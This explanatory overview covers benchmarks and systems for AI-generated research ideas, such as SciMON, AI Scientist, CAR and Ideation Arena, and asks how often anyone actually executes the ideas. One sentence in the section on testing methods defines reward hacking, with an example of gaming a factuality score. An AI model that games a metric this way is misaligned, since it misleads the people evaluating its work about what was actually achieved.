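# Benchmarks for AI-generated research ideas, and whether the ideas are ever carried out

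## What a research idea is and what it means to test one

A research idea, or research proposal, is a written plan for a study. It consists of a problem, a method that might solve it, and an experiment to test whether the method works. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now write such plans by the thousand. Researchers have built benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring, to find out how good the plans are.

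Ideation means producing research ideas. Execution means implementing an idea, running its experiment and recording the result. A model can write a proposal in minutes, while a person may need weeks to carry it out, so most benchmarks score only the written description. This is called text-only evaluation. Most of the evidence comes from machine learning, where an experiment is usually a piece of code. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), an overview of research automation, separates execution through code from execution through scientific software, laboratory robots or human experts, and finds that code is the most common of these in machine learning.

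### One idea from proposal to paper

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) compared ideas from a language model with ideas from human researchers. They gave the model and the researchers the same worked example of a proposal, which they had summarised from a 2023 paper by Shehzaad Dhuliawala and colleagues. The proposal addresses hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce plausible but false statements. Its method, Chain-of-Verification, is a prompting method, so it changes the instructions a model receives but not the model itself.

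In this method, the model drafts an answer to the user's question, writes questions to check the draft, answers those questions, and then writes a corrected answer. For example, suppose a user wants the names of some politicians born in New York, and the draft lists Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg. The model then gives their birthplaces as Chicago, Queens and Boston, and drops Clinton and Bloomberg. Si and colleagues wrote this example by hand as part of the proposal to illustrate what should happen, so it is not evidence that the method works.

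The proposed experiment would test Chain-of-Verification with three language models on two datasets: MultiSpanQA, a set of factual questions that the models must answer from memory, and FactScore, which tests the accuracy of short biographies. Success is measured by factual correctness. The baseline, meaning the existing method or score that a new idea has to beat, is direct prompting, in which the model just answers the question. A shorter version of the proposal includes tougher baselines, among them chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step before it answers. Chain-of-Verification could beat direct prompting and still lose to chain-of-thought prompting, so a claim that an idea "works" is hard to interpret without knowing the baseline.

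Ideation ends with this document. During implementation, somebody has to turn it into working prompts and code, and gaps appear. The plan doesn't specify how many checking questions the model should write, and OpenAI no longer offers Text-Davinci-003, one of the three models it calls for. The model must also answer the checking questions without seeing its own draft, or it may simply repeat the draft's mistakes. A hasty programmer could miss this detail, and the code would still run without errors but test a different method. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI tools for every stage of research, lists code that runs but implements the wrong algorithm among the field's standing problems.

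Once the code is correct, the researcher only has to run the baseline and the new method on the same questions and compare their scores. The researcher then writes a paper that reports the results and describes where the method helped and where it did not. If the method fails, the proposal's fallback plan is to check whether the model's questions were relevant and its answers to them correct, and to publish that analysis instead.

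### Who proposes, who runs and who judges

The ideator is the model or person that proposes an idea, and the executor is the one that implements and runs it. Dhuliawala and colleagues filled both roles for Chain-of-Verification, but in a benchmark different parties often fill them. *IdeaScientist* (2026) objects in general to judging ideas by running them because the outcome mixes skill at ideation with skill at implementation, so a poor result can come from a bad idea or from bad code. One remedy is to keep the executor the same while the ideators change. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in one of the comparisons in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) did it throughout *TasteVal*, where the model under test only describes experiments and interprets their results, and a second model, the same in every run, writes all the code.

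A model usually runs inside a scaffold, the program that handles its prompts, retrieval, tools and rounds of revision. An ideator's scaffold might fetch recent papers on hallucination, add them to the prompt with the Chain-of-Verification example, ask for many short ideas, delete near-duplicates and expand the best of the rest into full proposals. The same model may produce worse ideas in a plainer scaffold, so a benchmark score measures the model and its scaffold together.

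A language-model judge is a language model that researchers prompt to score or compare ideas, usually because experts are slow and expensive. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026), the prompt instructs the judge to act as an extremely demanding scientific reviewer and score each idea from 1 to 10 for validity, feasibility, significance and clarity. The judge scores novelty from 1 to 5 using a separate prompt that includes related papers for comparison. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) distinguishes pointwise judgment, in which the judge assesses one idea at a time, from pairwise judgment, in which it picks the better of two. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the idea already labeled as better, and guessing gives 50%.

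Contamination means that a model has seen, in training or through a search, the answer that a benchmark requires it to find. Chain-of-Verification has been public since 2023. If a recent model proposes it as a cure for hallucination, or predicts correctly how it fares against direct prompting, it may only be recalling the paper. Benchmark builders have several defences:

- Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, used dates. Every test item includes at least one idea published after 1 June 2024, when the training knowledge of their main model ends, and their search tool returns only earlier papers.
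- Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took their questions from papers that were not yet public.
- Jaffe and Sherburn wrote new tasks from scratch and keep them secret. The price of secrecy is that outsiders cannot inspect the tasks.

### What a reader can know before the experiment

Si and colleagues (2024) had expert reviewers score each proposal from 1 to 10 on novelty, feasibility, expected effectiveness and excitement, and give an overall score. A reader can learn much more about some of these qualities than others from a written proposal.

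Novelty is whether an idea differs from existing work and brings fresh insight. A 6 on the scale means notable differences, probably enough for a new paper. The novelty of Chain-of-Verification depends on whether somebody had already made a model check its own answers in this way, and no experiment could change that. A reader can therefore judge novelty from the text, given a thorough search and a cutoff date. Si and colleagues counted everything online before July 2024 as existing work. The reader still has to find the closest earlier paper and decide whether the difference matters, which Si and colleagues concede is hard even for experts. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) narrowed the task to the research question alone, because judging a full idea also requires assessing its method, feasibility and empirical promise.

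The same form defines feasibility as whether a typical doctoral student in computer science could carry out the project in one to two months, with plenty of paid access to commercial models but few graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run and train large models. A reader can see at once that Chain-of-Verification needs only prompts and model calls. Other obstacles, such as an unsuitable dataset or a vague step, often become apparent when someone tries to carry out the project. A survey, *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025), similarly distinguishes systems that estimate feasibility by comparing an idea with older ones that succeeded from systems that run or simulate the idea, which is possible only in fields with the necessary simulators or equipment.

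Expected effectiveness is a forecast of how likely the method is to beat existing baselines. Whether Chain-of-Verification will do so can't be determined from the proposal alone. Short factual questions are easier to get right than long answers, so the checks may catch errors in the draft. But a model that has wrongly placed Clinton's birth in New York may repeat the error when asked about it separately. When Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had researchers carry out such proposals, they replaced expected effectiveness on the review form with effectiveness, which reviewers scored from the experiment's results. They also added soundness, a score for the technical quality of the finished work and its experiments. An idea's ideation-execution gap is its score after execution minus its score as text, so a negative gap means the score fell. Scores fell much further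 for ideas written by a language model than for those written by people.

Excitement is how much an idea would matter if somebody executed it as a full project. A reader can judge from text whether hallucination is an important problem, but the size of the advance depends on the result, and it is easy to imagine a good one. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* makes the assumption of success explicit in its judge prompt, which defines significance as the value of a contribution if the idea works as intended. A high excitement score given before execution is best read as conditional on the idea working, which nobody has yet observed.

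### Six ways to test an idea

The test that takes the least effort is to rate the text. Experts or a language-model judge read the Chain-of-Verification proposal and score it, and their scores are the final result.

Published research offers an outside standard for scoring ideas. Researchers can choose a published paper as the target paper and measure how close a model's ideas come to it. With the Dhuliawala paper as the target, an ideator would score well for proposing that a model check its own answers. Kong and colleagues describe several benchmarks that draw on published work, including IdeaBench, with 2,374 influential papers, and AI Idea Bench 2025, with 3,495. HindSight, which they also list, splits the literature by date and scores ideas by the impact of later work. The weakness of this approach is that a good idea gets no credit if nobody has published it.

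A published result can also serve as the answer to a prediction task. Wen and colleagues build each item from a research goal, descriptions of two competing ideas, and a label showing which idea won on more benchmarks. An item might compare Chain-of-Verification with direct prompting. Both ideas come from the same paper's experiments, because different papers may use different settings, and the researchers discard ties. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) takes its correct answers from public leaderboards. These tests measure the forecaster's skill, which might later help in choosing among new, untested ideas.

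The remaining tests involve new experiments. A human executor can spend weeks carrying out the proposal, then give reviewers the code and a short paper. A machine executor needs a narrower setting. Si and colleagues, in their 2026 work on automated execution, define a research environment as a problem together with baseline code, a benchmark, fixed training and evaluation data, and a metric. For Chain-of-Verification, the environment would be a program that prompts a model directly with the MultiSpanQA questions and scores its replies. The executor changes the program to implement the idea, runs it and returns the new score.

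When ideas are executed automatically, the completion rate is the share of ideas whose implementation runs and returns a valid result. Best-of-N is the best result among N ideas that a model produced independently and an executor ran. It is a poor measure of the typical idea, since one success among fifty is enough to make it high. Reward hacking is raising the measured score without doing what the score was meant to measure. For example, if biographies were scored only by the share of their statements that are true, a program could score very well by writing one safe sentence about each person.

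In the last kind of test, an AI system carries a project through to a finished paper, which people then review. Kirgis and colleagues give an agent (a model that can plan and use tools over many steps) the central question of an unpublished paper. The researchers who wrote that paper then grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission. Because they judge the choice of approach, code, analysis and prose together, it is hard to tell how good the original idea was.

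| Way of testing | What counts as the right answer | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rating the text | The opinion of experts or of a language-model judge | $25 per expert review in the 2024 study by Si and colleagues; a model call or two for a judge |
| Comparing with later papers | A target paper, or the impact of later work | Model calls and the labour of assembling the papers; no experiment |
| Predicting a known result | The idea that won when somebody ran both | About 9 minutes of an expert's time per prediction for Wen and colleagues; model calls for a machine |
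| Execution by people | The result against baselines, as expert reviewers score it | Roughly $2,900 per idea, before computing costs, in the 2025 study by Si and colleagues |
| Execution by machines | The score on a fixed benchmark, against the baseline's score | Eight GPUs for 25 minutes per model-training idea in the 2026 study by Si and colleagues; $282 for a run of many experiments by the best model that Jaffe and Sherburn tested |
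| Review of a finished project | The reviewers' verdict on the paper | Six days, $3,000 in model credit, GPU time and days of expert grading for Kirgis and colleagues |

The $2,900 is the sum of about 103 hours of work at $20 an hour, a $600 bonus, and four or five reviews at $50 each. The total depends heavily on the wage. Jaffe and Sherburn value an expert's time at $119 an hour, which would bring the 103 hours alone to more than $12,000. Machine-made papers, by contrast, can cost far less to produce than to have an expert read carefully. Kong and colleagues report that a fully automated system can produce one for as little as $15.

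## Systems that generate research ideas, and which of them run the ideas

Most idea generators give a language model some published papers, have it draft an idea, and then either revise the draft or choose among many drafts. They differ in how they pick the papers and in what triggers a revision. Later systems have kept many parts of the designs from 2023 and 2024, though the models those designs ran on are now far out of date.

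### From published papers to a proposal

In *SciMON*, Wang, Downey and colleagues (2023) gave a model a short description of a research problem and a seed term for the idea to focus on, and asked for a one-sentence idea. Their program first retrieves "inspirations", which can be solutions to similar problems, entries in a graph of which methods researchers have used for which tasks, or titles of related papers. After the model writes a draft, the program finds the 20 most similar ideas in a collection of older papers. If any score above 0.6 for similarity, where 1 means practically identical, the program shows the model those ideas and tells it to write something significantly different. This repeats until no earlier idea scores above 0.6.

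One of their examples is live speech translation, where a program must decide where one unit of speech ends and the next begins. The model first proposed a pause prediction model. After two rewrites, the idea was called "Adaptive Speech Unit Boundary Detection" and included attention mechanisms and reinforcement learning. The final version is less similar to the older papers, but the additions are stock components that could go into almost any proposal. With the best version of the system, raters found the first rewrite more novel than the draft about 56% of the time. In a separate comparison, they judged the published paper's idea to be significantly more technical and novel than the model's in 85% of cases. Passing a similarity check is evidence that an idea differs from earlier ones, but it doesn't show that the idea is good.

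*ResearchAgent* (Baek, Jauhar and colleagues, 2024) uses criticism to revise its ideas. The system starts from one highly cited paper and adds papers linked to it by citations, keeping those with the most similar abstracts. It also looks for useful concepts that these papers don't mention. It counts how often pairs of concepts occur together across the literature, then scores each outside concept *e* by P(*e*) × ∏ P(*c* | *e*), where *c* runs over the concepts in the selected papers. A concept scores well if it is common and tends to occur alongside the concepts in those papers. For instance, if "database" is frequent in medicine but rare in haematology, the system may suggest it for a haematology project.

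The model then writes the problem, the method and the experiment in that order, using the earlier parts as input for each step. Reviewing agents, which are models prompted to criticise, score each part on five criteria, and the model rewrites it. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) compares 35 research agents and reports that ResearchAgent's scores level off after three rounds. Those rounds add no new papers or experimental results, so a higher score means that the text suits the reviewing agents better and doesn't show whether the method works.

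*Chain of Ideas* (2024) begins with a different complaint, which is that a model given a heap of loosely related papers tends to combine things that do not belong together. Its system, CoI-Agent, puts the papers in order of development:

1. The model turns the topic into several search queries, and each query retrieves one anchor paper.
2. The program works forward from the anchor by choosing the most relevant paper that cites it, and repeats this from the new paper.
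3. It works backward by having the model read the anchor and pick the reference it most directly builds on. It stops at a set length or at a milestone paper with more than 1,000 citations.
4. The model describes how each paper led to the next, predicts where the trend is going, and writes an idea that continues it.
5. A novelty checker compares the idea with retrieved papers and can send it back for another round.
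6. The ideas from the different chains compete in pairs, and the winner gets an experiment plan.

On 50 topics, ten researchers ranked CoI-Agent's ideas above those of the other automated systems. The researchers and a model judge both placed them roughly level with ideas from real papers overall and higher on novelty and significance, but the researchers ranked them well below on clarity, feasibility and expected effectiveness. The ideas in the real papers had already worked in practice, while nobody had tried CoI-Agent's.

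VirSci (Virtual Scientists) simulates a research community. It forms teams from author profiles, and the simulated researchers discuss the topic within and between teams, retrieve papers as they go, and agree on an idea. It is hard to tell how much such a design contributes, because developers usually test their own system with their own prompts and judge. *AlphaIdeaBench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran eight published scaffolds, including VirSci's, on the same model. Their average scores from a model judge differed little, ranging from 4.02 to 4.31 out of 5. Replacing a strong model with a weak one in the CoI-Agent scaffold lowered its score from 4.31 to 1.84. The scaffold did affect the kind of proposal. When given a survey listing several open problems, CoI-Agent combined more than one of them 84% of the time, while SciMON kept to a single problem 88% of the time.

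The agent that Si and colleagues built for their 2024 study wrote about 4,000 short ideas per topic, of which roughly 200 remained after it removed near-duplicates. It expanded these into full proposals, discarded any that were too close to a retrieved paper, and ranked the rest by having a model compare them in pairs. Sampling more ideas would add little, because the model starts producing mostly duplicates long before the budget runs out.

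Newer generators also use information about how earlier papers were received. In *ResearchStudio-Idea*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) sorted 1,947 machine learning papers, made up of conference talks, highly cited papers and rejected submissions, into 15 recurring ways of arriving at an idea. Their generator, IdeaSpark, chooses one to three of these patterns to suit the problem and drafts one idea. It then searches for earlier work that might have anticipated the idea, and checks the idea for the failings of similar rejected papers. Rejected papers followed the same 15 patterns as the others, so following a pattern does not guarantee quality. Model judges preferred IdeaSpark's proposals to those the same model wrote without it, but Zhao and colleagues did not test whether the ideas work.

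### Systems that continue into experiments

The AI Scientist, which Lu and colleagues released in 2024, carries out its own research ideas and writes papers on the results. It starts from a working code template, drafts and criticises ideas, and searches Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, for similar work. It then edits the code, runs an experiment, revises its plan up to five times based on the results, and writes the paper. The AI Scientist-v2, from 2025, needs no template. It searches a tree of experiments in which each node is a version of the code with its results, and extends the most promising nodes.

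Li and Chen point out that both versions fix the idea before the first experiment. After a disappointing result, the system can change the code or the plan, but it cannot reconsider its hypothesis as a human researcher might.

Agent Laboratory starts from an idea supplied by a person. Agents in the roles of doctoral student, postdoc and engineer then review the literature, run the experiments and write the report. Its results therefore provide evidence about execution but very little about ideation. AI-Researcher, by Tang and colleagues, reads the literature, proposes its own idea, expands it into a plan, writes the code, and revises the code after comments from an advisor model. The agent by Si and colleagues is unrelated, although its public code is also called AI-Researcher.

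In 2025, several systems began using results to choose the next idea. Dolphin labels each result as an improvement, no change or a decline, and gives the model the past ideas that helped. It leaves out the numbers, so the model can't distinguish a narrow failure from a bad one. DeepScientist keeps a memory of its findings and draws on it before forming a new hypothesis. ASI-Arch, which designs neural network architectures, records an analysis of each design's shortcomings and uses it when designing a successor.

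One of these pipelines, FARS, produced 100 papers in 228 hours of continuous running, according to Kong and colleagues.

### Ideas that went to a biology laboratory

Google's AI co-scientist is a group of agents that proposes biomedical hypotheses. According to *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026), a supervisor interprets the research goal, and other stages search the literature, write hypotheses, criticise them, rank them in a tournament and develop them further. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) note in *What Proves You Wrong* that the criticism stage can reject a hypothesis as disproved.

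The experiments take place outside the system. Gottweis and colleagues, who introduced it in 2025, had it suggest existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Experts chose a handful to test, and some inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory. Another test used lab-grown liver tissue to examine suggested targets for treating liver fibrosis.

Robin, which the research organisation FutureHouse also presented in 2025, takes part in more of the research cycle. FutureHouse used it to look for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss. Robin proposed drugs and experiments, people did the lab work, and Robin analysed the data and proposed the next round. It identified ripasudil, a drug already used for glaucoma, which made cultured retinal cells better at clearing debris.

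These experiments provide evidence that rating the written ideas could not. But they were done in cells and tissue, so they do not show that any of the drugs helps patients. In the leukaemia study, people also first picked the most promising candidates to test, so the success rate among tested drugs is probably higher than it would be for the system's ideas in general.

### Which parts of a system help

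A typical generator combines retrieval, repeated revision and some theory of creativity, so its overall score can't show which part is useful. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, built a system whose parts they could switch off one at a time. The Creative AI Researcher, or CAR, retrieves up to 20 papers on a topic and extracts a graph of their problems, methods, results and limitations. An agent then develops an idea by editing the graph with four operations:

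- *Bisociate* joins two unconnected concepts through a new one. In one run it linked HuBERT, a speech model, to diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step, through a new concept called latent target diffusion.
- *Analogize* carries a relation between one pair of concepts over to another pair.
- *Explore* adds a new concept next to one already in the graph.
- *Elaborate* makes a proposed concept more specific.

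The program checks the form of every edit and rejects any that break the rules. In the main study, it rejected 218 of 1,656 attempts. These checks make an idea's origin easier to trace, but they do not test whether the idea makes scientific sense.

Model judges scored ideas from CAR and four alternatives on 40 topics, once with GPT-5.4 writing the ideas and once with GLM-5.2. The alternatives were a single prompt, the agent of Si and colleagues, and the ideation stages of the two AI Scientists. With both models, the first AI Scientist scored highest for feasibility and the Si agent lowest. With GPT-5.4, the Si agent scored highest for originality and the first AI Scientist lowest. CAR scored about the same as the Si agent for novelty and somewhat higher for feasibility.

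Yu and colleagues then compared the full system with nine reduced versions. All ten used the same papers, so the comparison cannot show whether reading the literature helps. The table gives the difference in methodological novelty, a score out of 10 for how far an idea's method departs from the methods that retrieved papers have applied to the same task.

| What CAR is compared with | Difference with GPT-5.4 | Difference with GLM-5.2 |
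|---|---|---|
| One step, with no mention of creative operations | +0.40 | +0.36 |
| One step, with the operations described in the prompt | +0.31 | +0.20 |
| Repeated revision without the operations | −0.02 | +0.37 |
| Shuffled labels on the links in the graph | −0.04 | +0.19 |
| No checks on the edits | −0.05 | +0.10 |

The other four versions each lacked one operation, and no single removal made a clear difference on both models. None of the nine novelty differences was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The estimates tend to favor working in several steps over writing the proposal in one, but the experiment gives no good evidence that the creative operations improve ideas more than free revision does.

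The same study also ran some ideas from CAR and the AI Scientist-v2, using the same executor for both, and the researchers counted how often each entry scored strictly higher than its rivals on the same task. On eight machine learning tasks, CAR won 75.0% of these comparisons and the AI Scientist-v2 won 56.2%. On nine biomedical tasks, CAR won 64.8%, the AI Scientist-v2 won 53.7%, and a human reference won 72.2%. The two systems' average scores were much closer, at 0.167 and 0.160 on the machine learning tasks and 0.810 and 0.806 on the biomedical tasks. Each method had only one run per biomedical task, and the organisers of that benchmark have since rebuilt six of the tasks, so the biomedical results may change.

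On one machine learning task, recognising unfamiliar inputs, Yu and colleagues could not find the proposed training method in the executor's saved code, so the score probably belongs to a different method. They ran only the full version of CAR, so its components have been compared only as text.

### An audit of systems and benchmarks

Two published comparisons help show how often anyone runs the ideas. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) lists 26 benchmarks, most of which test engineering, the reproduction of known results or data analysis. Four are about ideation, all of which rely on a language-model judge. Only five of the 26 connect ideation to execution in a closed loop. The survey by Wang, Yuan and colleagues covers 27 works, two of which are literature reviews. At least four of the other 25 include new experiments on a model's ideas: the AI Scientist, the AI co-scientist,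 Abdel-Rehim and colleagues' laboratory study of breast cancer treatments, and HARPA, which generates testable proposals and uses the outcomes of running some of them.

IdeaBench and ResearchBench are classified differently in the two lists, as model-judged in one and as scored against a target paper in the other. Both labels fit because a model compares the idea with the paper. Garikaparthi and colleagues place MLR-Bench, which takes its topics from workshop calls for papers, under closed-loop research but mark the loop as missing. Zhou and colleagues say it also scores experiments and writing. Its agents probably run experiments without using the results to generate new ideas, which would explain the difference.

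The table below combines these lists with the systems described above. It leaves out benchmarks that test only engineering or the reproduction of a known result. In LiveIdeaBench, which supplied the 40 topics for the CAR study, models generate ideas from a single keyword. Lit2Test, the benchmark in *What Proves You Wrong*, requires every proposal to state which result would refute it.

| System or benchmark | Did anyone run its ideas? | Who ran them, and how many | What the score is based on |
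|---|---|---|---|
| SciMON | No | – | Expert ratings of the text |
| ResearchAgent | No | – | Ratings of the text by people and a model |
| Chain of Ideas | No | – | Pairwise choices by ten researchers and a model |
| VirSci | No | – | Comparison of the text with published papers |
| IdeaSpark | No | – | Model judges, on 100 research problems |
| Agent of Si and colleagues | Yes, in a later study | Researchers; 43 ideas, including human-written ones | Expert reviews of the results |
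| CAR | Yes, some | Machine; up to 102 ideas | Benchmark scores; model judges for the rest |
| AI Scientist | Yes | The system; dozens per template | A model's review of the paper |
| AI Scientist-v2 | Yes | The system; three papers submitted | Workshop reviewers |
| Agent Laboratory | Runs a person's idea | The system | Ratings of its reports |
| AI-Researcher (Tang) | Yes | The system | Model judges, against published papers |
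| AI co-scientist | Yes, a few | Laboratory scientists | Effects on cells and tissue |
| Robin | Yes, a few | Laboratory scientists | Effects on cells |
| HARPA | Yes, some | A machine executor | Ratings and records of the runs |
| IdeaBench, AI Idea Bench 2025, ResearchBench | No | – | Closeness to a target paper |
| LiveIdeaBench | No | – | A panel of model judges |
| HindSight | No | – | Impact of later papers |
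| AlphaIdeaBench | No | – | A model judge, on 100 tasks |
| Lit2Test | No | – | A model judge, on 800 proposals |
| MLR-Bench | Yes | The agent being tested | A model judge |
| ResearchGym | Yes | The agent being tested; 15 main runs | The original paper's own metric |
| Automated executor of Si and colleagues | Yes | Machine; hundreds of ideas | Benchmark scores |

The table covers 24 systems and benchmarks, three of which share a row. For 12 of them, nobody ran the ideas. For 11, somebody ran at least some of the model-generated ideas. The remaining one, Agent Laboratory, runs ideas that people supply. Five of the 11 base the score on a measurement, such as accuracy on test data or an effect on cells. Another five rely on human or model reviewers who read the finished work, and HARPA combines ratings with records of its runs.

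The 24 entries are a selection of well-known or recent work, so these proportions do not describe the whole field. Including systems such as Dolphin and DeepScientist would increase the number that run their ideas. A system can also be marked "yes" when very few of its ideas were run. CAR's developers had judges score up to 400 of its ideas as text in the main comparison and ran about 100 others, while the laboratory teams tested only a handful. If the table counted ideas instead of systems, the share that anyone had run would probably be much smaller than 11 in 24.

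## Ideas rated as text by experts and by language-model judges

### Machine ideas against human ideas

In 2024, most developers of idea generators had a few people or a model score the output. Si and colleagues wanted firmer evidence, so they recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text. Forty-nine of them wrote one idea each, and 79 reviewed ideas. Some did both, but nobody reviewed their own idea.

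The writers chose from seven topics, such as factuality, coding and safety. They had ten days to write a proposal and received $300, with a $1,000 bonus for each of the five best proposals. Every idea had to concern prompting, so that other people could later carry it out without much hardware. Whenever a writer picked a topic, the agent also produced an idea on it, because otherwise the scores might have reflected which topics people and models prefer.

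The reviewers scored 49 ideas in each of three conditions:

- Human ideas came from the recruited writers.
- AI ideas were the proposals that the agent itself ranked highest.
- AI ideas with human reranking came from the same agent, but the study's first author chose them.

Only 17 proposals appeared in both AI conditions, so the agent's ranking differed a good deal from the expert's. A model rewrote every proposal in the same style to hide who had written it, and the first author checked that the human ideas kept their content. In a small trial, experts did no better than guessing at telling the AI ideas from the human ones.

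The AI ideas averaged 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, and the human ideas averaged 4.84. The difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Both averages are below 6, the score for an idea that differs notably from earlier work. Reviewers rated the AI ideas slightly lower on feasibility, but the study was too small to establish that difference.

The comparison favours the agent in one respect, because each person wrote a single idea while the agent produced thousands of drafts and submitted only those it ranked highest. Researchers may also have kept their best ideas for their own papers. The result reflects what a user might get from such a system after selection, and a typical draft could be much worse.

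The agent chose among its ideas by comparing them in pairs, because models did badly when Si and colleagues asked them to predict review scores directly. In a test on 1,200 submissions to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly identified which of two submissions had been accepted 71.4% of the time, and GPT-4o 61.1%. The agent therefore used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to run a five-round tournament among its ideas.

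The human reviewers often disagreed, with agreement of 56.1% where guessing would give 50%. An average over many reviews can still be reliable when individual scores are this noisy. The study is therefore good evidence that reviewers found the AI ideas more novel on average, but it doesn't reliably show which particular ideas were novel.

### Choosing between two ideas

*Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 6,000 judgments from 105 computer science researchers about which of two ideas was better. Unlike scoring ideas from 1 to 10, choosing between two doesn't require a reviewer to have a consistent sense of what each score means.

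Each task starts from a published paper that introduces a method. The model receives the titles and abstracts of the works that the paper cites, but not the paper itself, and has to propose a new method without searching for anything else. An expert in the area then sees proposals from two unnamed systems side by side and picks A, B, "tie" or "both bad" for each of overall quality, novelty, feasibility, significance and specificity.

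Chen and colleagues turn the votes into a leaderboard by giving each system *i* a strength *s*ᵢ. They assume that system *i* beats system *j* with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ)). They count "tie" and "both bad" as half a win for each side, choose the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely, and convert the strengths into Elo ratings, the scale used in chess.

The leaderboard has 24 entries, made up of 14 plain models and five agent scaffolds that each ran on two models. GPT-5.1 came first, with a rating of 1,294. DeepSeek V3.2 had a rating of 1,100 on its own and 1,277 inside AI-Researcher, the system by Tang and colleagues. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the ideas produced with AI-Researcher would beat DeepSeek's own about 73% of the time. Experts rated DeepSeek's ideas lower with the other four scaffolds, at 930 with VirSci, 911 with ResearchAgent, 872 with SciMON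 and 821 with MOOSE-Chem, a system for chemistry hypotheses. But Chen and colleagues had switched off retrieval for every entry, and SciMON normally revises its ideas by comparing them with older papers, so its low rating is weak evidence about the complete system.

At least two experts voted on 3,888 of the pairs. They agreed 56.8% of the time on overall quality and 53.8% on feasibility, the lowest of the five. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.61 for overall quality. If the experts could choose only A or B, that alpha would correspond to about 80% agreement, much higher than 56.8%. Ties probably explain the difference, since experts who answer "A" and "tie" don't agree but don't contradict each other.

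The ranking itself hardly depends on who voted. When Chen and colleagues recalculated it with random halves of the experts, the average rank correlation with the full leaderboard was 0.98, where 1 means the same order. That rules out a leaderboard that a few eccentric raters produced. It doesn't rule out a bias that most raters share, and there are signs of one:

- Between systems of similar strength, experts preferred the longer proposal 53–59% of the time, depending on the quality they were judging.
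- Adjusting for length changed the leaderboard noticeably, with rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.88 between the old and new orders.
- Ratings on all five qualities correlated above 0.95. Either a system that is good at one is good at all of them, or experts form one general impression and report it five times.

Ratings for overall quality tracked those for specificity especially closely. The highest-rated systems wrote out formulas, algorithms and experimental plans, while the lowest-rated ones wrote something more like an abstract. Detail makes a proposal easier to carry out, but a model can also describe in detail a method that doesn't work.

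An idea's similarity to the paper behind the task had almost no correlation with its overall rating (−0.04), so experts weren't simply rewarding models for guessing what the original researchers did. In small pilots in biology and physics, each with four experts, GPT-5.1 also ranked first and GPT-4o last among four systems.

### How TASTE raised agreement between experts

Averaging thousands of votes is a workable way to rank systems, but a benchmark for judges needs a dependable answer for each pair of ideas. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried to build such a benchmark for AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals in response to 45 prompts. In one example, the model had to propose research that would help a company whose defences do well in tests and then fail against new attacks.

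Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience rated the proposals. For each prompt, four of them read the three proposals, scored each from 1 to 5, and recorded their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They had about six minutes to read each proposal and about four to discuss it.

Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, who had not been in the same conversation.

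| Rater's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All ratings | 53% | 49% |

Across all ratings, agreement was close to chance before discussion and slightly lower afterwards. It rose only among ratings in which the researcher had strong confidence, which made up less than a fifth of the comparisons. This may be because a researcher who has misread a proposal finds out during discussion and either lowers their confidence or corrects the score.

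Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs in which one researcher had strong confidence in both scores after discussion and the scores differed by at least two points. They allowed pairs from different prompts and used no proposal more than ten times, which left 92 pairs. To estimate how well a human expert would do, they drew scores for the two proposals from researchers outside the original rater's discussion. These scores favoured the same proposal as the original rater 77% of the time on the 85 pairs that allowed the comparison. In a summary of the work, they report 83% agreement on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

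The 77% agreement estimate isn't circular, because the people who supplied it had no part in choosing the pairs. But it covers only the easy pairs, where one expert was sure and saw a large difference, and these are a small minority of cases. For two arbitrary proposals, the table suggests that a second expert would agree with the first at a rate close to chance.

### How well models predict expert choices

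Chen and colleagues also gave their pairs to 14 language-model judges. The best, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, matched the experts' votes on overall quality 72.6% of the time, and the worst, GPT-4o, 59.5%. Guessing would match them 50.6% of the time.

The model's 72.6% isn't directly comparable with the 56.8% agreement between experts, so it doesn't show that the model is the better judge. Suppose each expert independently picks the generally preferred idea with probability *p*. Two experts then agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which equals 56.8% when *p* is about 68%. No judge could match individual votes more often than that, so the two percentages must measure different things. They probably count ties differently or cover different pairs.

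Feasibility was the hardest quality for the models to judge. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 64.6%, and 11 of the 14 judges scored 60% or lower. Noise in the experts' votes may explain some of this, since the experts also agreed least about feasibility.

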